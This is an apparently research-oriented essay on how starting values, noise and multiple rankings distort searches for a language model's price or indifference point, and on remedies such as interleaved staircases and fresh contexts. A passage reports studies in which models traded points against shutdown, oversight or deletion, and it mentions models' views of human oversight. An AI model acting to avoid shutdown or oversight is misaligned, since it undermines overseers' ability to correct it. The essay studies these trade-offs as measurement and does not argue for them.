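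The researchers then let the models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in the direct comparisons. The models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases, and their remaining answers matched their forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. One would expect this if forced answers to close comparisons had added noise to the rankings.

When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Part of this drop comes from the method, which excludes neutral answers and so leaves few decisions for building a ranking. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's preferences contradict one another.

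"Depends" is also weaker evidence for the range reading than "Equal", because a model that answers "Depends" may have a definite preference in every situation and need more details to state it. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends" in the direct comparisons, while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal" in about 70% of cases. Like the other four studies of coherence described below, *Mind the Gap* did not vary a starting value. It shows that models often lack a clear preference, but not that the starting value would determine which point in a stable range a model gives.

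Models can also give a definite answer when they have no basis for one. For one task in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a set of preferences and asked them to compare two bundles. When the preferences didn't determine the answer, two models almost never said they couldn't decide, although they correctly answered every matched question that did have an answer. The task tests reasoning about preferences supplied by someone else, so it is only indirect evidence about a model's own. Still, a firm "yes" at some step of a search may not reflect a firm preference.

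### Stable ratios and arbitrary amounts

A model may rank outcomes consistently even if the amounts it gives depend on where the search starts. Ariely and colleagues found this pattern in people and called it coherent arbitrariness. To test for it in a model, a researcher could search for how many dollars of damage the model would accept to prevent each of three injuries, starting every search at $1,000 in one run and at $100,000 in another.

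| Injury prevented | Result from $1,000 | Result from $100,000 | Relative to a finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken finger | $2,000 | $8,000 | 1 |
| Broken arm | $6,000 | $24,000 | 3 |
| Broken hip | $20,000 | $80,000 | 10 |

The second run gives prices four times as high, for a logarithmic anchoring index of 0.30, but they are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 10. The researcher can conclude that a hundredfold change in the starting amount did not change the ranking of the injuries. The researcher can also reasonably predict that a third run starting from $10 million would give the same ratio, which is easy to test.

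The result doesn't justify any dollar amount. If the choice is between a broken arm and $15,000 of damage, the first run implies that the model would let the arm break, and the second implies that it would accept the damage. An auditor who wanted to know which outcome the model considers worse would get an answer that depended on the starting point the auditor chose.

The ratios may be wrong too. Suppose the start has a lasting effect on every price, as in the weighted average on a logarithmic scale that applies to searches in one conversation. It then pulls all three prices towards the same number, which shrinks the ratios between them. To recover the unbiased ratios, the researcher has to raise each measured ratio to the power 1 / (1 − 0.30), or about 1.43. The ratio of 10 between a hip and a finger becomes about 27, and the ratio of 3 between an arm and a finger becomes about 4.8. The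 two runs would agree on the ratios only because their starts had distorted them in the same way.

If instead the start affects only the first price, and the model sets the others by comparison, then the model weighs the injuries 1 to 3 to 10. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher can leave money out and ask whether the model would rather prevent one broken hip or various numbers of broken fingers. If the model switches from the hip to the fingers at about 10 fingers, it set the later prices by comparison; if it switches at about 27, the start affected every price. The numbers of fingers should come from a fixed list in random order, because searching for the switching point would need another starting value.

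A model can also easily keep its prices consistent within one conversation, because it can see its first price and scale the others to match. The ratios would be much better evidence of a stable ranking if they stayed the same when the researcher asked about each injury in a new conversation.

Researchers can't take a stable ranking for granted either. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, some people did not already have a sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. A model could similarly have no settled view of whether human oversight of its work is good or bad. Researchers who only offered it compensation for oversight would not discover this, because they would be assuming that oversight is bad.

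### Noise around a stable average

The difference between two runs may also be due to chance. To support this objection, researchers would have to repeat the whole search many times from each start and show that the averages converge. If the difference stays the same size while its margin of error shrinks, chance does not explain it.

Ford and colleagues made this kind of check on prices, though not on starting values. They treated each answer as the sum of the answer implied by the best-fitting set of item values, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise. They asked each of six models 300 questions, asking each question 15 times, always in a fresh context.

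One test compared the stated price changes between two offers with the differences between maximum prices for single items. Across 48 comparisons per model, the two measures disagreed by more than noise could explain in 42% of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other four models in between. In 2% to 13% of cases, the measures clearly ranked the two offers in opposite order.

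Another test checked whether the values of small changes add up. If one change to a flight is worth $30 to a user and a second is worth another $40, both together should be worth $70. The values failed to add up in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the errors were generally smaller.

Some of the statistical failures were small errors in practice. The best single set of item values missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. These percentages are hard to compare because the questions were structured differently in each domain.

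The study shows that averaging doesn't reliably produce a consistent valuation, which weakens the noise objection in general. However, the models were estimating what a described user would pay, so the inconsistencies may be in their understanding of the user rather than in their own preferences. The closest link to starting values is that the questions about two offers listed prices, while those about single items did not. These prices could have acted as anchors, but Ford and colleagues did not vary them to test this.

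### More than one ranking

Inconsistent choices could also come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

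Some of the choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues used strong stochastic transitivity to test whether noise around one ranking could explain such patterns. Under this rule, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Violations were larger than chance would produce in nearly all combinations of model and task, and they remained significant when the wording and order were held fixed.

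The rule assumes that every item is equally noisy, so choices based on a single ranking can break it if the model's view of some items varies much more than its view of others. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows for this by giving each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't directly refute that model. A real cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is harder to explain, because a ranking with independent noise of that kind would produce one only by chance.

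Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model draws one of several rankings each time it chooses. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. For the car, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

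A model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused about a fact when it placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers also acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like separate rankings.

The study involved no offers or starting values, but its account also applies to searches for an indifference point. A model might accept up to $50,000 of damage under one ranking and up to $500,000 under another, and draw each ranking half the time. If each offer were made in a fresh context, the model would accept any offer between those amounts half the time. Every offer in that range would then meet the definition of an indifference point, so the result of a short staircase would again depend on where it started. Averaging many searches would give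 a figure between the two amounts that matches neither ranking.

This looks much like a range of acceptable amounts unless the model is allowed to answer "Equal". Inside the interval, a model with no settled view should then answer "Equal", while one that switches between two definite rankings should keep answering yes or no.

### Whether more of a good thing counts for more

A search for an indifference point also assumes that the model's choice changes only once as the offer rises. If it changes more than once, the starting offer can determine which switching point the search finds. Suppose a model accepts damage up to $60,000, refuses it between $60,000 and $150,000, accepts it again up to $215,000, and refuses anything higher. A staircase with small steps would end at $60,000 if it started below that amount and at $215,000 if it started above that amount, even if the model always gave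 the same answer to the same offer.

*Incoherent Values?* tests a similar assumption with graded statements instead of amounts. The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a school with barely adequate teaching to one with excellent teaching. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

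Models compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. As the ladder statement improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often as before. A sequence of seven results passed only if no result was lower than the one before it, so a single dip from 50% to 48% failed the sequence. The table shows the share of sequences that passed for models tested both with and without reasoning.

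| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5%. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So they could tell which step was better, but didn't apply that judgement consistently when the alternative was something else.

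The researchers conclude that reasoning improves coherence more than size does. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, and the medium-sized model in that family was more coherent than the largest. But reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid was less coherent with it.

The pass rates are low partly because the test is strict. If two neighbouring steps were equally attractive and every answer were a coin toss, the higher step would get fewer votes 44% of the time. The models ran at temperature 0, so their answers were less random than that, but small dips could still come from noise or from steps that differed too little. A base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%. Its score was based on exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip probably caused a failure. Across all configurations, a smooth trend in one direction described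 most of the results well.

Coherence also seemed to vary by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. That may be right, but the averages come from four ladders on life and species, one on religion and three on personal freedom, which is too few to support a general claim about subjects.

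The researchers excluded statements that differed only in quantity, such as sums of money. A model might handle dollar amounts more consistently than descriptions. The study is therefore a reason to check for several switching points in a search, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for the point on a numerical scale at which a model changes its choice. Eight models, instructed to maximise their points, played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also had an unpleasant consequence for the model, such as shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The prompt gave the size of the consequence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked each question 50 times with no conversation history.

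Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant link between the size of the consequence and the model's choice. Only five met the criteria for a coherent trade-off, one gradual and four with an abrupt switch. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

These categories measure how tidy the responses were more than whether the model had a preference. A model that always takes three points may be following its instructions consistently, yet it counts as having no trade-off. GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of a restriction on its capabilities, but this counted as weak because the pattern was irregular. In the one gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the same restriction, it is unclear what the model was weighing because the prompt mistakenly described the ends of the scale as lengths of shutdown.

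Mikaelson and colleagues asked separate questions and did not vary a starting value, so their results can't show how a search would have unfolded, but they do provide a reference for one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached 50%, then stopped taking them. A search over the same scale in fresh contexts should find that switch from either end. The model's response to losing computing power was irregular, so searches on that scale starting from 0 and from 10 could end in different places even if the start didn't influence any single answer.

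## Interleaving unrelated scenarios and other remedies

If a search gives different results depending on its starting point, the researcher can change either the search or the prompt. Interleaving changes the search by putting questions from unrelated scenarios between its steps, so that no offer directly follows the previous one from the same search.

Suppose a researcher wants three figures from a model: how much property damage it would accept to prevent an injury, how much extra a user should pay per night for a hotel room with a view, and how many trees a town should cut down to shorten commutes by ten minutes. Each figure needs its own bisection. The researcher asks the first question from each bisection, then the second question from each, and so on. The answers below are invented.

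| Question | Scenario | Offer | Answer | Next offer in this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injury | $320,000 | Refuses | $160,000 |
| 2 | Hotel view | $40 | Accepts | $60 |
| 3 | Trees | 500 | Refuses | 250 |
| 4 | Injury | $160,000 | Accepts | $240,000 |
| 5 | Hotel view | $60 | Refuses | $50 |
| 6 | Trees | 250 | Refuses | 125 |

Each answer determines only the next offer in its own scenario. With six steps per search, the last injury offer is question 16, so 14 questions separate it from the first, compared with four in an ordinary bisection. The researcher can also choose the next scenario at random so that the model can't predict it.

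Interleaving matters only when the questions share a conversation, because a fresh context contains no earlier offers to separate.

### Two staircases at once

The technique comes from psychophysics, the measurement of how people perceive physical stimuli. *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics* (Cornsweet, 1962) describes a staircase for hearing, in which each click is quieter if the listener heard the previous one and louder if they didn't. Nearly all the clicks are soon close to the hearing threshold, so the method needs few trials.

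Listeners also soon notice how the experimenter chooses the clicks. According to Cornsweet, someone who has answered "no" four times in a row judges the next click by a different standard than they started with. Someone who knows the rule could produce plausible data without listening. Cornsweet's main concern was that honest listeners might bias their answers in the same way without meaning to.

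He considered scattering clicks of random loudness through the series but rejected the idea because they would waste trials and act as anchors themselves. His solution was to run two staircases for the same click from different starting points and use a table of random numbers to choose which one supplied each trial. A listener who ignores the clicks can't keep both staircases level, because their answers make the loudness drift up or down. If the staircases meet and stay level, the listener must be responding to the sound. The article illustrates this with sample runs but does not measure how much bias the method removes.

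Researchers still use interleaved staircases on people. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) measured how far a teleport in a virtual environment can overshoot or fall short before users notice. One staircase began with an obvious error and another with an undetectable one, and the software chose between them at random. The study also mixed trials with forward errors, backward errors and no error, so it interleaved searches for different thresholds as well as two searches for the same threshold.

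Interleaving unrelated scenarios hides each search less well than Cornsweet's design did. His listeners could not tell which staircase a click belonged to, because both used the same sound. A model can use the word "injury" to identify which earlier offers belong to the current search, and those offers are all still in its prompt.

### What is known about interleaving in language models

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of interleaved searches on a language model, though one may exist in a forum post or a developer's report. Becquey and colleagues came closest when they suggested mixing random dilemmas into their search for a model's idea of justice. Their proposal resembles the method Cornsweet rejected, because the random dilemmas would concern the same trade-off as the search and could influence its result.

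Some experiments on language models include unrelated questions as a precaution. *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models interpret sentences, put three filler trials before each pair of test questions so that one pair would not affect the next. Using three fillers this way does not show that three are enough.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) provides evidence that unrelated questions can be harmless. It tested Jev, an online service that returns probabilities for a choice between options. Adding between 1 and 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to a call changed the average probability of the first option by less than 0.0006. Adding a question about one of the options had no effect either, so Jev seems to process each question in a call separately. If so, there was no influence for interleaving to remove,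 and the result may not apply to chat models, which process the whole prompt together.

### The case for and against

Interleaving unrelated scenarios puts more text between one offer and the next, so earlier offers should matter less if the model gives less weight to text further back in the prompt. It could also make the model less likely to treat a new offer as a move in a negotiation or a request to reconsider, because the offer would no longer come straight after the answer to the previous one.

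Distance from an earlier message may not weaken its influence much, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted a text about the assistant's identity and output format into long coding sessions and measured its effect up to about 100 messages later. The text had a larger effect than a placebo of unrelated content with the same number of turns, and the gap did not shrink with distance. Some versions repeated the text every 30 messages, and a description of the model's role is more relevant to its later responses than an old price is. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume an early message loses its influence just because a conversation is long.

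The other scenarios can also influence the model's answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) studied how models' behaviour carries over from earlier turns to later ones, and found the clearest carryover for refusals to answer. A model that declines to put a price on an injury might then also decline to price a hotel view, even though it would readily do so in a separate conversation.

Numbers in the interleaved scenarios may act as new anchors. In the earlier example, the travel-booking model's unbiased price is $100 and the first offer has a weight of 0.3. Suppose the researcher interleaves a scenario about a $1 million building, and that weight is split equally, with 0.15 on the first offer and 0.15 on the $1 million.

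| | Result from $10 | Result from $10,000 | Geometric mean | Logarithmic anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | $50 | $398 | $141 | 0.30 |
| Interleaved search | $282 | $794 | $473 | 0.15 |

In this example, interleaving halves the index but moves the results further from the true value of $100, because the new number pulls both searches upwards. A researcher who checks only whether the two starts agree would miss this shift and think the remedy had worked.

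### Changing the search in other ways

Iterative searches on language models can already use many calls. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) bisects for up to 20 steps on each of 27 questions, or up to 540 calls. Each question offers a fixed sum now or a larger sum after a fixed delay, and the search varies the larger sum until the model changes its choice. If the model still prefers the immediate sum when the delayed one is 20 times as large, the researchers record that they found no switching point. This helps avoid reporting the edge of the range as a preference.

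Halving a range twenty times narrows it about a millionfold, which is far more precise than most models' answers justify. Ten halvings would still narrow it about a thousandfold, and the calls saved would be enough for a second search from a different starting point.

The table compares the main alternatives for a single price that would take six questions in an ordinary bisection.

| Procedure | Calls | Bias it can remove | When it is unsuitable |
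|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaving with two other searches | 18, or 6 if the researcher needs the other two results anyway | Perhaps part of the influence of earlier offers and answers | The study concerns an uninterrupted series of offers |
| Fresh context for each question | 6 | Influence of earlier offers and answers | The study concerns behaviour within a conversation |
| Low and high starts in separate runs | 12 | The pull of the start, but only if the two pulls cancel | Nobody knows roughly where the indifference point is |
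| Fixed grid of 40 amounts in random order, ten answers each, all in fresh contexts | 400 | Influence of earlier text and of the search rule | Calls are expensive, or the plausible range is very wide |
| Both option orders | 12 | Preference for a position | The order has a meaning, such as which event happened first |

Interleaving requires more computation than separate conversations with the same number of calls, because each call includes the whole conversation so far. If all questions and answers are equally long, the model must process 171 question-lengths of text for 18 interleaved questions, 63 for three separate conversations of six questions, and 18 when each question has a fresh context. Developers can reduce the difference by storing text that the model has already processed.

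Starting a fresh context is the easiest way to stop earlier text from influencing an answer, although the search rule can still influence it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used separate sessions for this reason. It also warns that ten answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent observations, so a researcher who repeats one trade-off many times still knows little about others.

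Researchers sometimes need a shared conversation. In one experiment from the same study, models were asked to reconsider an answer in the conversation where they had given it, because real users ask for this. But any change could then have come from the instruction, the conversation history, or both. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would need to include it with the original question in a new session.

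Each request to a model includes the full conversation, so a researcher who wants to know what the model values late in a long conversation can save that conversation once, add the $320,000 offer to one copy and the $160,000 offer to another, and compare the answers. Each copy then contains only one offer. This method is unsuitable only for studying how models respond to a series of offers, as in a negotiation, because the first offer's influence is then part of the result.

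**Starts from both sides.** Cornsweet's two staircases share a session, but with a language model it is better to run them in separate conversations. If the travel-booking model is given starts of $10 and $10,000 in the same conversation, and each has a weight of 0.15, both staircases settle at $141. A researcher could take this agreement as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the start, even though the same two anchors have distorted both staircases equally. In separate conversations, the two results would differ, and the researcher would see the problem.

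Two starts that are equally far from the unbiased value may still not cancel out, because one can pull harder than the other, as the high anchors did in Owusu and Feldman's experiment. If the unbiased value is $100, a start of $10 with a weight of 0.2 gives $63, and a start of $1,000 with a weight of 0.4 gives $251. The geometric mean of these results is $126. With many random starts, the researcher can plot the result against the start and see whether the pull is the same throughout the range.

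**A fixed grid.** A grid of amounts has no starting value, but the researcher should still present each amount in a fresh context. Cornsweet notes that a fixed set of stimuli pulls people's judgements towards the middle of the set. Two conditions measured with the same set therefore look more alike than they are. A model shown the whole grid in one conversation could be biased in the same way. With a fresh context for each amount, the model has no access to the rest of the grid.

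The main difficulty is choosing the range. A grid from $1 to $10 billion with ten amounts for each factor of ten has 101 amounts. A researcher can make fewer calls by first asking about 11 amounts, each ten times the last, and then adding 20 amounts in the interval where the answers change. With ten answers per amount, that takes 310 calls instead of 1,010. The second stage depends on the first, but the first always uses the same amounts in random order, so the result still doesn't depend on a starting value.

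With two options, asking each question in both orders doubles the number of calls. Nine options have 362,880 possible orders, and Owusu and colleagues averaged over 20 random ones for each question.

Stopping an iterative search when the two orders disagree can make the result depend on where the search started, so running one complete search in each order and reporting both prices is safer. In the earlier example of GPT-4o and the car, the prices would be $1,750 and $5,250, and the gap between them shows how much the order matters. Removing a general preference for accepting requires a second version of the question that asks about refusing, because swapping the options does not remove it. With both precautions, the six-question search takes 24 calls.

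### Changing only the prompt

It would be simpler to keep the search and tell the model to avoid the bias, but such instructions have had limited success. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, think about general principles first, ignore the anchor, or reflect on their answer, and none of these was an adequate remedy. Both models are old now, but *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also found that most prompts of this kind didn't help. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Opus 4.8's estimates varied with a stated threshold even when its reasoning was set to high.

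Lou and Sun had more success when they gave the model both a low and a high hint, much like the counter-anchors that Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei used on people. This worked only when the two hints fell on either side of the model's unbiased answer, as they did for 8 of 12 questions. If the unbiased answer is 100, hints of 50 and 200 can balance each other, but hints of 150 and 200 both push the answer up. To choose hints that balance, a researcher would already have to know roughly what the unbiased answer is, and in a valuation study that is what the researcher is trying to find out.

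**A rational role.** In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for a broader set of biases. One of their questions gives the model $1,000 and offers either $500 more for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Another gives it $2,000 and offers either a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are identical, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. Expected utility theory weights the value of each final outcome by its probability, so someone who followed it would make the same choice both times.

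Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow this theory made their answers only modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the instruction did not correct the bias effectively. The models were from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. More advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for Claude 2. Progress on factual questions is therefore not a reason to expect less bias in valuations.

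A role like this is also a doubtful remedy for a search over values. Expected utility theory requires consistent choices, but it doesn't determine how much damage is worth accepting to prevent an injury. A model could follow the instruction perfectly whether it accepted $1,000 or $1 million in damage per injury prevented. It might also give the values it associates with investors, which would replace one distortion with another.

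**Several estimates at once.** Another approach is to ask the model for a range of answers in the hope that some will be further from the anchor. Jhang asked for five estimates in a single response, each weighted by the model's estimate of its likelihood, and took the weighted average. The table shows the average logarithmic index for anchors that the prompt described as random.

| Model | One estimate | Five weighted estimates |
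|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 |

With five estimates, the answers after the high anchor were about 1.3 times those after the low one for Qwen3-8B and about 1.17 times for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang treats both changes as descriptive, and a planned test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no reliable difference between the two formats. The five estimates are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. In later experiments on probability questions, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. A researcher would have to test this remedy on each model before using it, and that test would already require measuring the bias.

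Jhang also found that telling a model to disregard information has a different effect from withholding it. Models read about a situation and its outcome, then estimated how likely that outcome had been. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates than when they had never seen it. Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang lists other possible explanations, such as the wording of the question. A fresh context avoids this uncertainty because it contains no earlier offer for the model to ignore.

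These prompt remedies were tested on separate questions and might work differently in a series of questions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) varied which document came first when models researched a question. When models encountered the documents step by step, the order affected nine of ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt contained all the documents in full, the study detected an effect in only one model. The two conditions differed in how much evidence the models had, so the step-by-step format may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, remedies that work in a single prompt need to be tested in multi-step searches.

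### An experiment that would decide the question

To find out whether interleaving works, a researcher could run the same searches from a low and a high start in four settings:

- **Shared context:** one conversation contains the whole search and nothing else.
- **Fresh context:** every question has its own conversation.
- **Interleaved scenarios:** questions from three unrelated searches come between the steps.
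- **Neutral filler:** text without offers, choices or amounts replaces those questions, with the same number of turns and the same length.

The wording of the main questions has to be identical in all four. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can tell words they produced from words they were given, compared fresh contexts with a growing history in six models. The version with a history also split each trial's instructions over several turns, so a difference between the two versions could come from either change.

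Searches from both starts also need to cover the same range, because otherwise their results could differ only because one search can't go as high or as low as the other. Suppose every search covers damage from $1 up to $10 billion, with a low start of $1,000 and a high start of $10 million. After the first answer, each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. If the model accepts $1,000 and refuses $10 million, each search has seven factors of ten left to cover, and eight more questions narrow this to a factor of about 1.07. A model that accepted everything would end near $10 billion from both starts and have an index of 0, so the researcher should set aside any result at the edge of the range.

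With 20 trade-offs and ten repetitions of each search, half in each option order, the experiment needs 14,400 main questions per model. The interleaved scenarios add 10,800. The filler needs no extra calls, because the researcher can write both sides of it in advance. The researcher then scores each trade-off in each setting by calculating the logarithmic anchoring index from the median results. If the medians were $500,000 after the high start and $50,000 after the low one, the index would be ln 10 / ln 10,000, or 0.25.

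| Shared | Fresh | Interleaved | Filler | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | The start has no effect, so these searches need no remedy |
| High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Interleaving works, but any neutral text of the same length would do |
| High | Near 0 | Near 0 | High | The other scenarios help in a way that added text doesn't, perhaps by disguising the search |
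| High | Near 0 | High | High | Earlier offers or answers keep their influence, and interleaving fails |
| High | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Added text helps, but further offers cancel the benefit, perhaps because the model still treats the conversation as bargaining |
| High | High | High | High | The search rule and the model's choices are enough to cause the bias, so interleaving can't remove it |

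Real results would probably fall between these cases. If the index were 0.30 in a shared context and 0.15 with interleaving, the remedy would have removed half of the dependence on the starting point. A negative index in the shared context would suggest that the model tends to repeat its earlier answers, since repetition usually carries a search past the indifference point.

If filler works, the reason could be either the longer prompt or the greater distance between the offers. *MWE-ECL* (2026) placed up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of neutral filler between a scenario and an ambiguous phrase, such as "spill the beans", whose meaning depended on the scenario. The paper notes that filler increases both the length of the prompt and the distance between the two passages. In the search, an extra version with all the filler before the first offer would separate these effects,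 because it lengthens the prompt without moving the offers apart.

The researcher could also vary the number of unrelated questions between the steps of a search. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) put 1, 3, 7 or 15 trials between repetitions of the same word to study how repetition affects models. Using the same spacings in a search would show whether the influence of earlier offers fades gradually, and how many unrelated questions are enough to remove it.

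The index alone doesn't measure whether a remedy brings the results closer to the model's unbiased valuation. When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 without history and 4.36 with an earlier score in the prompt. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. An index that compares only high and low anchors would be close to 0 here, despite the 0.64-point drop. The experiment therefore needs a reference value for each trade-off, measured on a fixed grid in fresh contexts. At 310 calls per trade-off, this adds 6,200 calls.

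The researcher should also choose the first offers in the other three searches at random, independently of the first offer in the main one. The researcher can then compare the price of an injury after a low first offer for the hotel view with its price after a high one. If the second price is higher, the hotel offers have acted as anchors, and scenarios without amounts of money would be better for interleaving.
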